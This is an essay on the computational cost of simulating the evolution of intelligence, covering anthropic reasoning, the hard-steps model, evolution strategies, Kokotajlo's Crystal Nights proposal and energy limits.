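- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a worm. A rough worm in a reasonable world might then be enough.
- There is a hard step between crows, octopuses or chimpanzees and people. The designer can expect clever animals fairly reliably but may have to run the last stage many times.
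- The common ancestor had an unusually extensible nervous system. A simulation would have to copy whatever made it extensible, and a worm with a generic network might never lead to anything clever.

The third possibility is hard to test on living animals because they all inherited the same nervous system. Simulations could compare ancestors with different neurons and growth rules, but a difference in how well they scale up might appear only after a very long run.

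### Why our own existence is weak evidence

We would find that human intelligence had evolved on Earth even in Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, where only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces it, because only planets that produce it have anyone to look at the evidence. This bias is called an *observation selection effect*. Octopuses and crows are useful evidence of how easily intelligence evolves because we could have existed without them.

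Unlike human intelligence, sonar could have been missing from Earth and we would still have been here to notice. Finding it here is therefore evidence that it is common on planets with observers. Suppose we start out thinking two theories equally likely, one on which 1 per cent of those planets have animals that use sonar and one on which all of them do. Because bats and dolphins use sonar, the second theory becomes a hundred times more likely than the first.

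How much we can infer from our existence about the odds of intelligence evolving depends on a disputed question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. The people are in separate rooms, numbered from 1, and can't communicate. You know all this, and then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

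Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some chosen group, called the reference class. Here, the class is everyone God created. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms; if it landed tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000. The probability of heads is therefore

1 ÷ (1 + 1/100) = 100/101

Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence alone also favours theories with more observers. Before you know your room number, tails is therefore a hundred times more likely than heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is one half.

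Shulman illustrates why somebody might accept SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you have good reason to think the coin landed tails. The disagreement is about whether existing is like getting a call, since people who weren't called can still notice that they weren't, while people who were never born can't notice anything.

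The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. Under SSA, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, we can't infer from our existence whether intelligence is common or rare, so we have to rely on other evidence, such as octopus intelligence and the timing of evolution. Under SIA, a theory becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers like us it predicts. If we start with equal odds, the theory that intelligence evolves easily becomes 10^1000 times more likely than the theory that it has a 1-in-10^1000 chance of evolving. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the biological evidence favoured the second theory by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve.

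SIA favours theories in which intelligence evolves easily, but only up to a point. People appeared on Earth only after about 4.5 billion years, and there is no sign that anyone else colonised it first, which would be odd if intelligence appeared quickly everywhere. SIA also gives extra weight to theories in which advanced civilisations run enormous numbers of simulated people, since many of those people could have experiences like ours. A few successful planets could then account for most of the observers, so SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

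A designer who accepted SIA could plan on a modest number of runs, provided the simulation resembled Earth closely enough. But SIA has consequences that many people reject. For example, it requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. It seems unwise to plan on a single run on the basis of SIA, particularly since the alternative to SIA sets no upper limit on the number of runs needed.

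### How the chance grows with time

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of evolution on Earth that intelligence is probably very rare. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve, and Earth can support life for perhaps 5.5 billion in total. The pace of evolution seems to have little to do with the Sun's lifetime, so there is no obvious reason for these periods to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. But if it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it evolves at all, as it did on Earth.

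The mathematics depends on *hard steps*, necessary changes whose average waiting time is much longer than the time available. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* sets out a short derivation. If a step takes α years on average, and is equally likely to happen in any year, the chance that it has happened by time t is

1 − e^(−t/α) ≈ t/α

The approximation works when t is much smaller than α. A step that takes 50 billion years on average has about a 10 per cent chance of happening in 5 billion. For n independent steps, we multiply the chances. If the steps must also happen in a particular order, we divide by n!, the number of possible orders, because only one of them counts:

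P(t) ≈ t^n ÷ (n! × α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

Everything on the right except t is fixed, so the chance of success grows as t^n. With five hard steps, doubling the time makes success 32 times more likely. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) points out that the same model has been used since 1953 to explain how cancers appear after a series of mutations, and that the power law has been confirmed for cancer. So the model works for at least one biological process, but it may not apply to the history of life.

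The formula also constrains how many hard steps there were. If all n steps happen within a planet's habitable period, the chance that they all happen within the first fraction f of it is f^n. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7 or 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, a figure Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson. They take the timing as a sign that there were fewer than eight steps. The test is lenient, because ten steps would still give 11 per cent, though twenty would give only about 1 per cent.

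The limit on the number of hard steps depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that a longer future implies proportionally fewer hard steps. If life had another 1.9 billion years instead of 1.1 billion, we would have appeared about 70 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable period. Only 8 per cent of planets that completed seven hard steps would have done so that early.

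Timing shows much less about how hard each step was. In Hanson's analogy, a person has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the people who succeed. For them, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a hundred will both have opened in about a quarter of an hour, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. Shulman and Bostrom add that the same would be true of a lock that normally takes a million years. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) generalizes this to n hard steps. The r-th is most likely to fall at a fraction (r − 1)/(n − 1) of the habitable period, however hard it was, so hard steps should be spread out fairly evenly.

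Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was probably no more than one hard step in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. In a survey of the literature, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) found that the most popular candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals and human beings. The first four appeared before worms or along with them, so a simulation that starts with worms might avoid most of the hard steps. If there were seven hard steps and the last was human intelligence, the chance that none of the other six fell in the 600 million years since the first neurons is about 40 per cent.

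### One long run or many short ones

Suppose the chance of success on one Earth-like planet is 10^-20, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic. The obvious correction is to multiply the cost by 10^20, because that is how many separate runs a designer should expect to need. But if the difficulty comes from hard steps, a single longer run does much better. A run k times as long has k^n times the chance of success, so to make up a factor of 10^20 it must be

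k = 10^(20/n)

times as long. With ten hard steps, that is a factor of 100; with four, it is 100,000.

These factors are slightly too small, because the power law holds only while success is unlikely. With ten equally hard steps, a run 100 times longer would actually succeed about 2 per cent of the time. The last column below gives the run length needed for an even chance of success, calculated with the full formula for waiting times.

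| Hard steps, all equally hard | How much longer by the power law | How much longer for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^10 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 170,000 |
| 7 | 720 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 100 | 210 |

If a run of normal length took 10^41 FLOP, the evolution anchor's figure for brains alone, one long run would take about 2 × 10^43 FLOP with ten hard steps and about 2 × 10^46 with four. Separate runs would take 10^61. The long run needs so much less because it keeps the steps it has already passed. If a separate run ends after three of four hard steps, the next must start over, whereas a longer run would need only the fourth.

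A designer could get most of this benefit without waiting so long. With four equally hard steps, each takes about 45,000 normal runs on average. The designer could start 45,000 worlds, wait until one passes the first step, and replace all the others with copies of it. This would take about as much computation as one long run, but the worlds could run in parallel. The method works only if a program can recognise each step, and Shulman warns that an important one, such as a nervous system that scales up well, might not be noticeable when it happens.

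A single larger world might also help, since twice as many creatures produce twice as many mutations. If each hard step is a rare mutation that can spread through the whole population, doubling the number of creatures has much the same effect as doubling the time. Splitting the same number of creatures among sealed worlds would lose this advantage, because a step taken in one world couldn't combine with a step in another.

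One long run saves this much over many short ones only if the steps are about equally hard, which can't be inferred from the timing. Suppose that nine of ten steps each take ten times the length of a normal run on average. For the chance of success in a normal run to be 10^-20, the tenth step has to take about 28,000 times the length of a normal run. An even chance of finishing then requires a run about 20,000 times longer than normal, compared with 210 times if all ten steps are equally hard. If there is only one hard step, a long run saves nothing. A designer who starts late enough to skip all but one of the hard steps therefore gains a great deal, but can't expect a long run to beat many short ones.

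A longer run also doesn't help with steps that a planet gets only one chance at, such as getting the right amount of water for intelligence to evolve. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* calls these "try-once" steps, and they add nothing to the exponent n. If one planet in a million is suitable, the designer needs about a million separate worlds, each run for as long as the hard steps require, unless somebody knows which property matters and can set it correctly.

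Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which some kind of nervous system appears quickly on nearly every planet but usually can't scale up to human intelligence. Whichever kind comes first fills the available niches and keeps better ones out. Carter's method couldn't detect this problem, because the timing of life would look normal on the planets where intelligence did evolve. A simulation stuck with the wrong nervous system could run for a trillion years without reaching human intelligence. The remedy is to run several worlds from different starting conditions, or to occasionally remove the dominant organisms.

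Disasters also matter more in a longer simulation. Carter's model assumes that hard steps are permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out the only organisms that had completed one. The chance of avoiding every such disaster falls exponentially with time, while the chance of completing the steps rises only as a power of time. In a simulation lasting 170,000 times as long as Earth's history, the added risk of disaster would outweigh the benefit of the extra time. But a designer can leave asteroids out, or save the world's state and restore it after a catastrophe, and can also keep the simulated sun from growing too hot. Catastrophes that open up niches for new kinds of animal might be worth keeping.

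### Did the environment set the timetable?

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence usually evolves quickly, because he saw no particular reason why our arrival should have been delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth scientists can suggest several reasons. For most of its history, the planet was not fit for humans, or even for animals, and life had to change it first.

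The main example is oxygen. The air had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues estimate from the highest-altitude permanent settlements that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level, so the atmosphere has reliably suited us for only about the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. Open fires need nearly 88 per cent, so a civilisation based on burning fuel couldn't have existed much earlier either. Cells with a nucleus probably needed far less oxygen, between 0.001 and 0.4 per cent of today's level, but the air probably lacked even that much for about the first half of Earth's history.

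The evidence that low oxygen caused a delay is weaker for animals. They seem to need 0.1 to 1 per cent of the present oxygen level, and geologists disagree about whether the air reached that long before animals appeared or only shortly before. A lack of oxygen can't have delayed the origin of life or the origin of photosynthesis. Mills and colleagues suggest other limits on when those could happen, such as the end of sterilising meteorite impacts and the cooling of the seas, but the temperature of the early oceans is uncertain.

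Anyone who doubts that the candidate steps were improbable also has to explain why each seems to have happened only once, since that is the main reason for thinking they were. The steps may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out and leaving no recognisable traces. Biologists long thought that a cell had swallowed a photosynthetic bacterium and made it a permanent part of itself only once, in the ancestor of plants and algae. Then they recognised that a small group of amoebas had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three species of these amoebas are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and gone extinct, probably nobody would know about them today.

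An evolutionary step that was likely to happen may also look unique because the first organism to take it prevented others from following. That organism may have filled the niche before a rival could develop, or changed the conditions that made the step possible. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, would have destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life first appeared. Humans may have done something similar by displacing the Neanderthals and other relatives.

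Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They argue that the steps might have happened repeatedly, but this doesn't show that they did, and no one has found a second surviving origin of life. Their proposal also needs the environmental changes to be likely. Some models suggest that oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved. If its rise was instead improbable, or required a planet of a particular mass and composition, then Earth was lucky in its geology rather than its biology. Telescopes may eventually help test this, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be fairly common on planets like Earth if life, photosynthesis and the build-up of oxygen are all reasonably likely.

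If hard steps determined how long intelligence took to evolve, the designer of a simulation needs a large population, a long run and a way to preserve rare gains. If the environment did, the designer needs to know which conditions each stage required, and can supply them from the start instead of waiting for simulated microbes to produce them. Oxygen mattered largely because it lets animals release more energy from food, so a simulation without chemistry might get the same benefit by making food more nourishing. Mills and colleagues treat these conditions as removing an obstacle to innovation rather than causing it, so plentiful energy wouldn't by itself make anything intelligent.

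If a simulation starts with the first neurons, supplying enough energy from the start could shorten the run by at most a third, because about 200 million of the 600 million years since those neurons passed before oxygen settled near its present level. A designer who starts with microbes might save billions of years, but only if the slow change in the environment did not also prepare the organisms for later evolution.

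## How much of the cost could designers avoid, and could they afford the rest?

Supplying energy from the start might shorten a run by a third, but the computation would have to fall by a factor of trillions for designers to afford it. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can perform roughly 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. The evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, not counting the computation needed to simulate the environment.

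Shulman and Bostrom thought that a designer could avoid many of natural selection's inefficiencies, but acknowledged that the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. A saving of five orders of magnitude would leave the anchor far too expensive, and ten would leave it about 300 times too expensive. Twenty-five would leave 10^16 FLOP, which a modern graphics card can perform in under an hour. Many past experiments have used more than that, so if savings that large are possible, nobody has yet worked out how to make them.

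### Selecting for intelligence

Much of natural selection acts on traits that have little to do with thinking. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of immune systems and parasites, which continually evolve in response to each other. A designer could leave out disease and let creatures breed according to how well they reason.

Animal breeding gives a rough idea of the gain. Other things being equal, the change in a trait per generation is proportional to the correlation between that trait and breeding success. If cleverness has a correlation of 0.1 with the number of offspring in the wild, a breeder who selects for cleverness alone would change it ten times as fast, or a hundred times as fast if the correlation is 0.01. So this saving is probably one or two orders of magnitude, unless big brains were usually such a burden that selection worked against them. In that case natural selection might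 never produce general intelligence, and the saving would have no definite size.

Selecting directly for intelligence requires a way to score it. Shulman and Bostrom credit Shane Legg (2008) with discussing a smooth range of pure intelligence tests, on which a slightly cleverer creature would score slightly higher. The best measurement of how much graded tests help comes from Avida, where rewarding simpler logic functions cut the number of runs needed to evolve the hardest one by a factor of roughly eight or more. The factor could be far larger, since no population evolved that function without those rewards. But it applies to only one logic function, and the researchers already knew the intermediate steps.

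Some of the proposed savings in computation overlap. A designer who breeds creatures only for their test scores has already stopped selecting for immunity, so "select for intelligence" and "skip unrelated traits" are largely the same saving, and multiplying them would count it twice. Other savings are small. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and a program could screen them all out, but if half of all births carried one, this would only halve the computation.

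### Fewer creatures and less luck

Reducing the population could save much more computation. Suppose a useful mutation occurs in one birth in 10^9. Among 10^21 worms, it would appear a trillion times in every generation, though a few hundred would be plenty. A population of 10^11 would still produce it a hundred times per generation and require ten orders of magnitude less computation.

But if the mutation occurs only once in 10^21 births, the smaller population has to run ten billion times as long, which cancels the saving. So if the path to intelligence includes hard steps that depend on rare mutations, nature's huge populations were less wasteful than they look.

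Another problem in very small populations is that luck decides whether a mutation spreads if its advantage is smaller than about one divided by the number of creatures. Williams's *How Randomness Can Flip Evolution* describes theoretical work by Ananda Shikhara Bhat and Vishwesha Guttal, which finds that random variation in a finite population can even reverse the direction of selection. These effects matter much more in a world of a thousand creatures than in one of a billion.

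Designers can also measure fitness more accurately than nature does. A worm that is slightly better at finding food may still dry out on its first day. Telling two kinds of creature apart takes roughly

(spread due to luck ÷ difference in ability)² tests

If luck makes the number of offspring vary by 100 per cent and the better kind of creature has a 1 per cent advantage, it takes 10,000 lives to tell which kind is better. In a controlled test where luck makes the number vary by only 10 per cent, it takes 100. The simplest way to reduce luck is to give every creature the same layout of food and the same weather. But creatures can evolve to fit a layout that never changes, so the designer has to vary it, which brings back some of the luck. Noise may also be useful. The essay *drift-diffusion threshold* argues that noisy selection on the structure of genomes can keep evolution from always stopping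 at the nearest improvement.

### Shorter tests and learning within a lifetime

Shulman and Bostrom thought a good test of a creature's competence could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for its whole natural life. If a nematode lives for 10^6 seconds, a test lasting 100 seconds reduces the number of operations by four orders of magnitude. The reduction shrinks as the creatures become more intelligent, since a test of language learning, for example, must last long enough for the creature to learn a language.

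Learning can reduce the amount of searching that evolution has to do. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated an extreme case, in which a skill was useless unless all 20 of its connections were right. With two settings for each connection, random mutation has about one chance in a million of producing the right combination. But if a creature is born with ten connections right and can try 1,000 random settings of the other ten during its life, it has about a 62 per cent chance of finding the answer. Creatures born with eleven right will usually find it sooner, so selection can favour partly correct combinations, which it could not do without learning. The computer still has to simulate the 1,000 attempts, so the saving depends on an attempt taking much less computation than a life.

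The easiest saving to quantify comes from simulating the world in fine detail only around the creatures. Limiting the finest cells to each worm's immediate surroundings, as in the estimate of 10^48 FLOP, takes about 5,000 times less computation than covering the whole planet with them. The total is still proportional to the number of worms. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield warns from long experience of writing simulators that each additional 1 per cent of fidelity takes far more than 1 per cent of extra effort and computation. This implies that the first reductions in fidelity save the most.

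### Evolution against gradient descent

Another inefficiency on Shulman and Bostrom's list is that natural selection makes no use of the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. *Gradient descent*, the method that trains nearly all current neural networks, depends on this kind of regularity. The program calculates, for every connection at once, whether strengthening it slightly would raise or lower the network's error, then adjusts all the connections to reduce the error. This takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, while running a mutated copy once gives only a single score.

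*Evolution strategies*, the method that trained POET's walkers, fall in between. In the version that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) sets out, each altered copy of the network has random noise added to all its connections, and the update is

new connections = old connections + α × average of (score × noise)

Here α sets the size of the step. The program first rescales the scores so that below-average copies count as negative, which means it moves the network towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. Natural selection has no equivalent of moving away from harmful noise, since the losers just die. The method also has no rival lineages or separate genomes, and it estimates a gradient by trial and error.

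In the worst case, an estimate as good as one true gradient needs about as many copies as the network has connections. For a billion connections, that takes some 300 million times as much computation as the true gradient. Many researchers therefore thought evolution strategies couldn't work on modern networks. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method could fine-tune every parameter of language models with billions of parameters. The paper also reported that it outperformed established versions of reinforcement learning in several respects, including tolerance of delayed rewards.

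*Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) explains why delayed rewards are less of a problem for evolution strategies than for common forms of reinforcement learning. Those forms add randomness to every action, so the noise in their estimate of how to improve the network builds up over a long task. Evolution strategies change the network once, at the start of each attempt, so the noise doesn't grow with the length of the task. But every attempt has to finish before the network can improve, so one slow attempt delays the rest, much as long lifespans slow evolution.

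The side effects are also disputed. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that Qiu and colleagues relied mostly on one dataset and didn't thoroughly check whether the models got worse at other things as training continued. It finds that models do lose abilities they had before.

For someone who wants to evolve intelligence from simple creatures, the starting point matters more than either result. Fine-tuning starts with a network that gradient descent has already trained on an enormous amount of text. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) cites work reporting that networks expert in various tasks lie densely around such a starting point. If so, even a fairly blind search will soon find one. Without that head start, the method needs far more copies. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch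 takes large populations, and that versions that compare only two copies per update are unsuitable. The recent successes therefore don't show that evolving intelligence from a worm would take little computation.

Gradient descent can't entirely replace evolution, because it needs an error that changes smoothly as the brain's connections change. Being eaten doesn't provide such an error, and neither does the choice between four legs and six. A designer could use evolution to find bodies, growth rules and learning rules, and gradient descent to train each brain during its life, much as Gupta and colleagues did with their jointed creatures. This could greatly reduce the computation needed for learning, but the search for bodies and learning rules would still be slow.

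A language model could make that search less random by proposing the mutations. *Position* (2026), which argues for this kind of guided evolution, tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the working methods of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, after each batch of ten attempts at a set of tasks. Performance kept rising over 12 rounds, whereas a simpler method soon levelled off, and larger guiding models gave better results. If such a guide could propose useful changes to a simulated animal, it might reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. But it would also bring in knowledge from human writing, so the run would no longer show that intelligence can evolve without that knowledge.

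### Could a neural network supply the world?

Learned world models, such as DeepMind's Genie 3, generate an environment with a neural network instead of calculating its physics. Whether this saves computation depends on what the network replaces. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while conventional forecasts take hours on a supercomputer. GraphCast can skip most of the steps in the physics calculation because it has learned their usual results.

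A generated scene is much less attractive as a replacement for a simple game. For example, a network of 10^10 parameters that produces 24 frames a second, each made of 1,000 pieces, would need about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s at two FLOP per parameter per piece. That is a thousand times as much as Minecraft needs. Generating one such view for each worm would take 5,000 times as much computation as giving each worm a graphics card, which already brought the total to 10^48. That much computation per creature might be reasonable for a few large-brained creatures, but not for a planet full of small ones.

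World models also learn from recordings, including video of the real world. This makes them realistic without anyone having to program the realism, but only where cameras have been. There is plenty of footage of streets but very little of wet soil as a nematode encounters it. Where there are no recordings, the network's output is guesswork, which evolving creatures are good at exploiting. Early systems were also unstable. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, called Mirage, a game engine of this kind, "extremely janky" and thought it needed more frames per second and more consistency. Those faults may well disappear, but the dependence on recordings is a more basic problem, because a world learned from footage of Earth contains the products of the evolution the designer is trying to repeat, including tools, buildings and people.

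### Kokotajlo's proposal

The most concrete plan for rerunning evolution with less computation is in forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude.) He asked what people could have built with the ideas of 2020 if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster and a large project could use 10^35 FLOP. One of his five answers is "Crystal Nights", named after a Greg Egan short story in which a billionaire has digital creatures evolve towards intelligence. Kokotajlo offers it as the project for anyone who thinks present neural networks lack some unknown ingredient, since evolution could search for it.

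The designers would build a planet-sized virtual world with better physics than any video game and stock it with many kinds of primitive creature, whose genomes are libraries of code that they mix by mating. The world could then run for up to a billion simulated years. Kokotajlo takes the full price from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, so the project has to be a million times more efficient than evolution. He suggests several ways to achieve this:

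- Start with large-brained land animals, which he thinks might save one or two orders of magnitude.
- Give the creatures "magic" advantages. Big brains cost them no extra food, they can come back to life a few times, and parents can pass parts of their trained brains to their young.
- Step in when competition is wasteful, as when males evolve ever larger antlers, or when a species is stuck. Raise the mutation rate beyond what suits the individual.
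- Scatter monoliths around the world that dispense food to creatures that solve reasoning puzzles. Some of them might also teach English.

He compares the effect of the monoliths to breeding dogs, which went much faster than the evolution of wolves.

A million-fold saving is less far-fetched than it sounds. Take a billion creatures with brains about the size of a mouse's, at 10^12 FLOP/s each, and run them for 100 million years:

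10^9 creatures × 10^12 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^15 seconds = 3 × 10^36 FLOP

The smaller population and later start bring the total to within a factor of 30 of Kokotajlo's budget, even without the other shortcuts. This assumes that a billion creatures are enough and that somebody can supply a working artificial mouse whose descendants could become intelligent.

The proposal's largest omission is the compute needed to simulate the environment. Kokotajlo describes a detailed planet, but Cotra's figure covers only brains. If he had to start from 10^48 FLOP, the shortcuts would need to save 13 orders of magnitude instead of six. The omission matters much less for the billion mice, because simulating each one's environment on a good graphics card would only double the total.

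One commenter on the essay, who worked in aerospace, doubted that people could build virtual worlds good enough for the purpose, because engineers often lack the data to model real physics. Kokotajlo replied that the world needn't be accurate, only complex in the right ways, and that the designers in Egan's story change the physics to make it easier to compute and more favourable to intelligence. This is a fair reply, but nobody knows which kinds of complexity are needed.

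The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to another of the five projects, a search for a working simulated human brain, and his objection also applies to this one. Running 100 generations of 100 simulated worm brains for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which he priced at $3, yet as far as he knew nobody had produced a convincing worm. He expected such a search to use up its budget on all the details that nobody knows how to specify, such as how the neurons connect to one another and to the senses. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than people, because a worm's genes can specify each of its 302 neurons individually. Shah pointed out that the search would cost only $300 even if worms were a hundred times harder.

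A third commenter was struck by how much suffering the designers in the story cause and how close they come to destroying humanity. If the simulated creatures could feel anything, a billion years of hunger and predation would raise the worry about suffering whether or not the project succeeded.

Kokotajlo estimated a 90 per cent chance that something transformative would come from that much computing power. That figure covers all five projects, most of which scale up ordinary neural networks, so it is weak evidence of how confident he was in this one.

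### The electricity bill

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts, which makes 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Cruder four-bit numbers raise this to nearly 10^13. But real programs fall short of the peak, and cooling and networking use power too, so 10^12 is a reasonable round figure. The evolution anchor then needs

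10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^12 FLOP per joule = 10^29 joules

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay puts the world's electricity generation in 2022 at 2.85 × 10^13 kilowatt-hours, or about 10^20 joules. At that rate, generating enough electricity for the anchor would take almost a billion years, longer than the 600 million years of evolution it covers. The last column of the table compares each total with the 3 × 10^28 FLOP that a gigawatt data centre can perform in a year. A year's electricity for such a data centre costs about $600 million at seven cents per kilowatt-hour, and its chips and buildings cost tens of billions.

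| Computation | FLOP | Years of world electricity | Orders of magnitude to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's budget | 10^35 | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| A billion mouse-sized brains for 100 million years | 3 × 10^36 | 30,000 | 8 |
| The evolution anchor | 10^41 | 1 billion | 12.5 |
| The anchor with a graphics card of world for each worm | 10^48 | 10^16 | 19.5 |

Shulman and Bostrom thought the gap might be as large as thirty orders of magnitude, but they were comparing their highest estimate with a computer that performed 10^16 FLOP/s. A gigawatt data centre performs about 10^21 FLOP/s, which narrows that gap by five orders of magnitude. A government that used 1 per cent of the world's electricity for ten years could reduce the figures in the table by another two and a half orders of magnitude. Even then, the anchor would require ten orders of magnitude more computation than was available.

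In *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, Winfield (2014) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He estimated that simulating and testing one creature with a brain as complex as a human's would take 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). He then multiplied by a million, a factor he called very optimistic, to cover the population, the generations, the other species and the failed runs. The total of 100,000 exajoules was about 200 years of all human energy use at the 2010 rate. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, that energy would power 10^35 FLOP, which exactly matches Kokotajlo's figure by coincidence.

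The estimate comes from Winfield's conference paper, *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, which gives the formula E = gpe for the total energy, where g is the number of generations, p the population and e the energy used to simulate and test one creature. He starts with a simple robot controller, which he treats as roughly comparable to a nematode's nervous system. Evolving it with a population of 100 robots over 1,000 generations takes ten hours on a workstation and uses 9,000 kilojoules. He estimates that evolving a human brain would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy as evolving the worm's.

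He doesn't show how he got 0.1 exajoules, but it is almost exactly 9,000 kilojoules times 10^10. If he got it that way, he scaled up the energy for the whole run of 100,000 robots and then multiplied by the population and generations again. Testing one robot takes only 90 joules. Starting from that figure, the same steps give about one exajoule, or some 30 years of a gigawatt data centre's energy use. This is no reason for optimism, because his factor of a million for population and generations is far too small for anything like natural evolution. With a billion creatures and ten million generations, the formula gives about 10^28 joules, a tenth of the energy for the evolution anchor.

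Winfield also estimated how much energy natural evolution used to produce humans. For a lower bound, he added up the food energy of our direct ancestors' populations and got about 8,000 exajoules, although the inputs in his table come to only 790. For an upper bound, he took all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured, 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules. From 790 exajoules to the upper bound is a range of almost ten orders of magnitude, and where the answer lies depends on how much of Earth's life was necessary for humans to evolve. Winfield thinks nobody can know that, because species are too entangled with one another. He expects artificial evolution to need whole ecosystems of co-evolving creatures too, which would raise the energy needed well above his estimate.

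More efficient chips would help only up to a point. At room temperature, Landauer's principle sets a minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules for each bit erased. If a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed, a perfect conventional computer would perform up to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, about three million times as many as today's. Kokotajlo's 10^35 FLOP would then need between one and ten gigawatt-years, which a rich company could afford. The evolution anchor would still need a million times as much energy. Unless engineers learn to compute without erasing bits, designers who want to rerun evolution will have to reduce the computation the search needs by a factor of at least a million, and by more if simulating the world takes more computation than simulating the brains.

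## What does AI built without simulated evolution show about the missing details?

AI developers have built software that does a great deal of skilled intellectual work by training large neural networks, mostly on text, code and images made by people, rather than by simulating evolution. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the set, declared the tier saturated. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it put this figure at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

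AI built without simulated evolution has taken far less computation than evolution. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs as of September 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is 200 trillion times as large. Newer models have probably taken more than Grok 4, but nowhere near enough to close the gap.

### Unnecessary or inherited?

Developers have built neural networks that can do mathematics without simulating soil, weather, parasites or predators. This is good evidence that engineers can reach much of human intelligence without computing those details, as expected from the argument from problem difficulty. It is much weaker evidence that a simulated evolution starting from nothing could leave them out, because the networks learned from text written by people and may have inherited the results of an evolution that had all the details.

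*Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 summary of Cotra's report, estimates how much computation a brain does while growing up by multiplying 10^15 FLOP/s by roughly 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. That is only slightly more than it took to train GPT-3, which was nowhere near human level. The essay explains the difference by saying that children aren't blank slates. The brain's structure already contains assumptions about which data to look for and how to use them, so a person's training data include, in a sense, everything their ancestors experienced.

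Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain does during childhood, but still a tiny fraction of the evolution anchor. Either most of evolution's computation was of no use to a trained network, or the network got the useful part from another source, and human text is the obvious candidate.

A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a 2022 post by Cotra, roughly estimated how much information is available to learn from. A person's senses take in about 10^6 bits a second, or 10^15 bits over some 30 years. Everyone who has ever lived took in a total of about 10^26 bits, and humanity's written knowledge amounts to about 10^12 bits. An animal learns from its own 10^15 bits and little else, while a person or a language model can also learn from the written knowledge, which summarizes everybody's experience.

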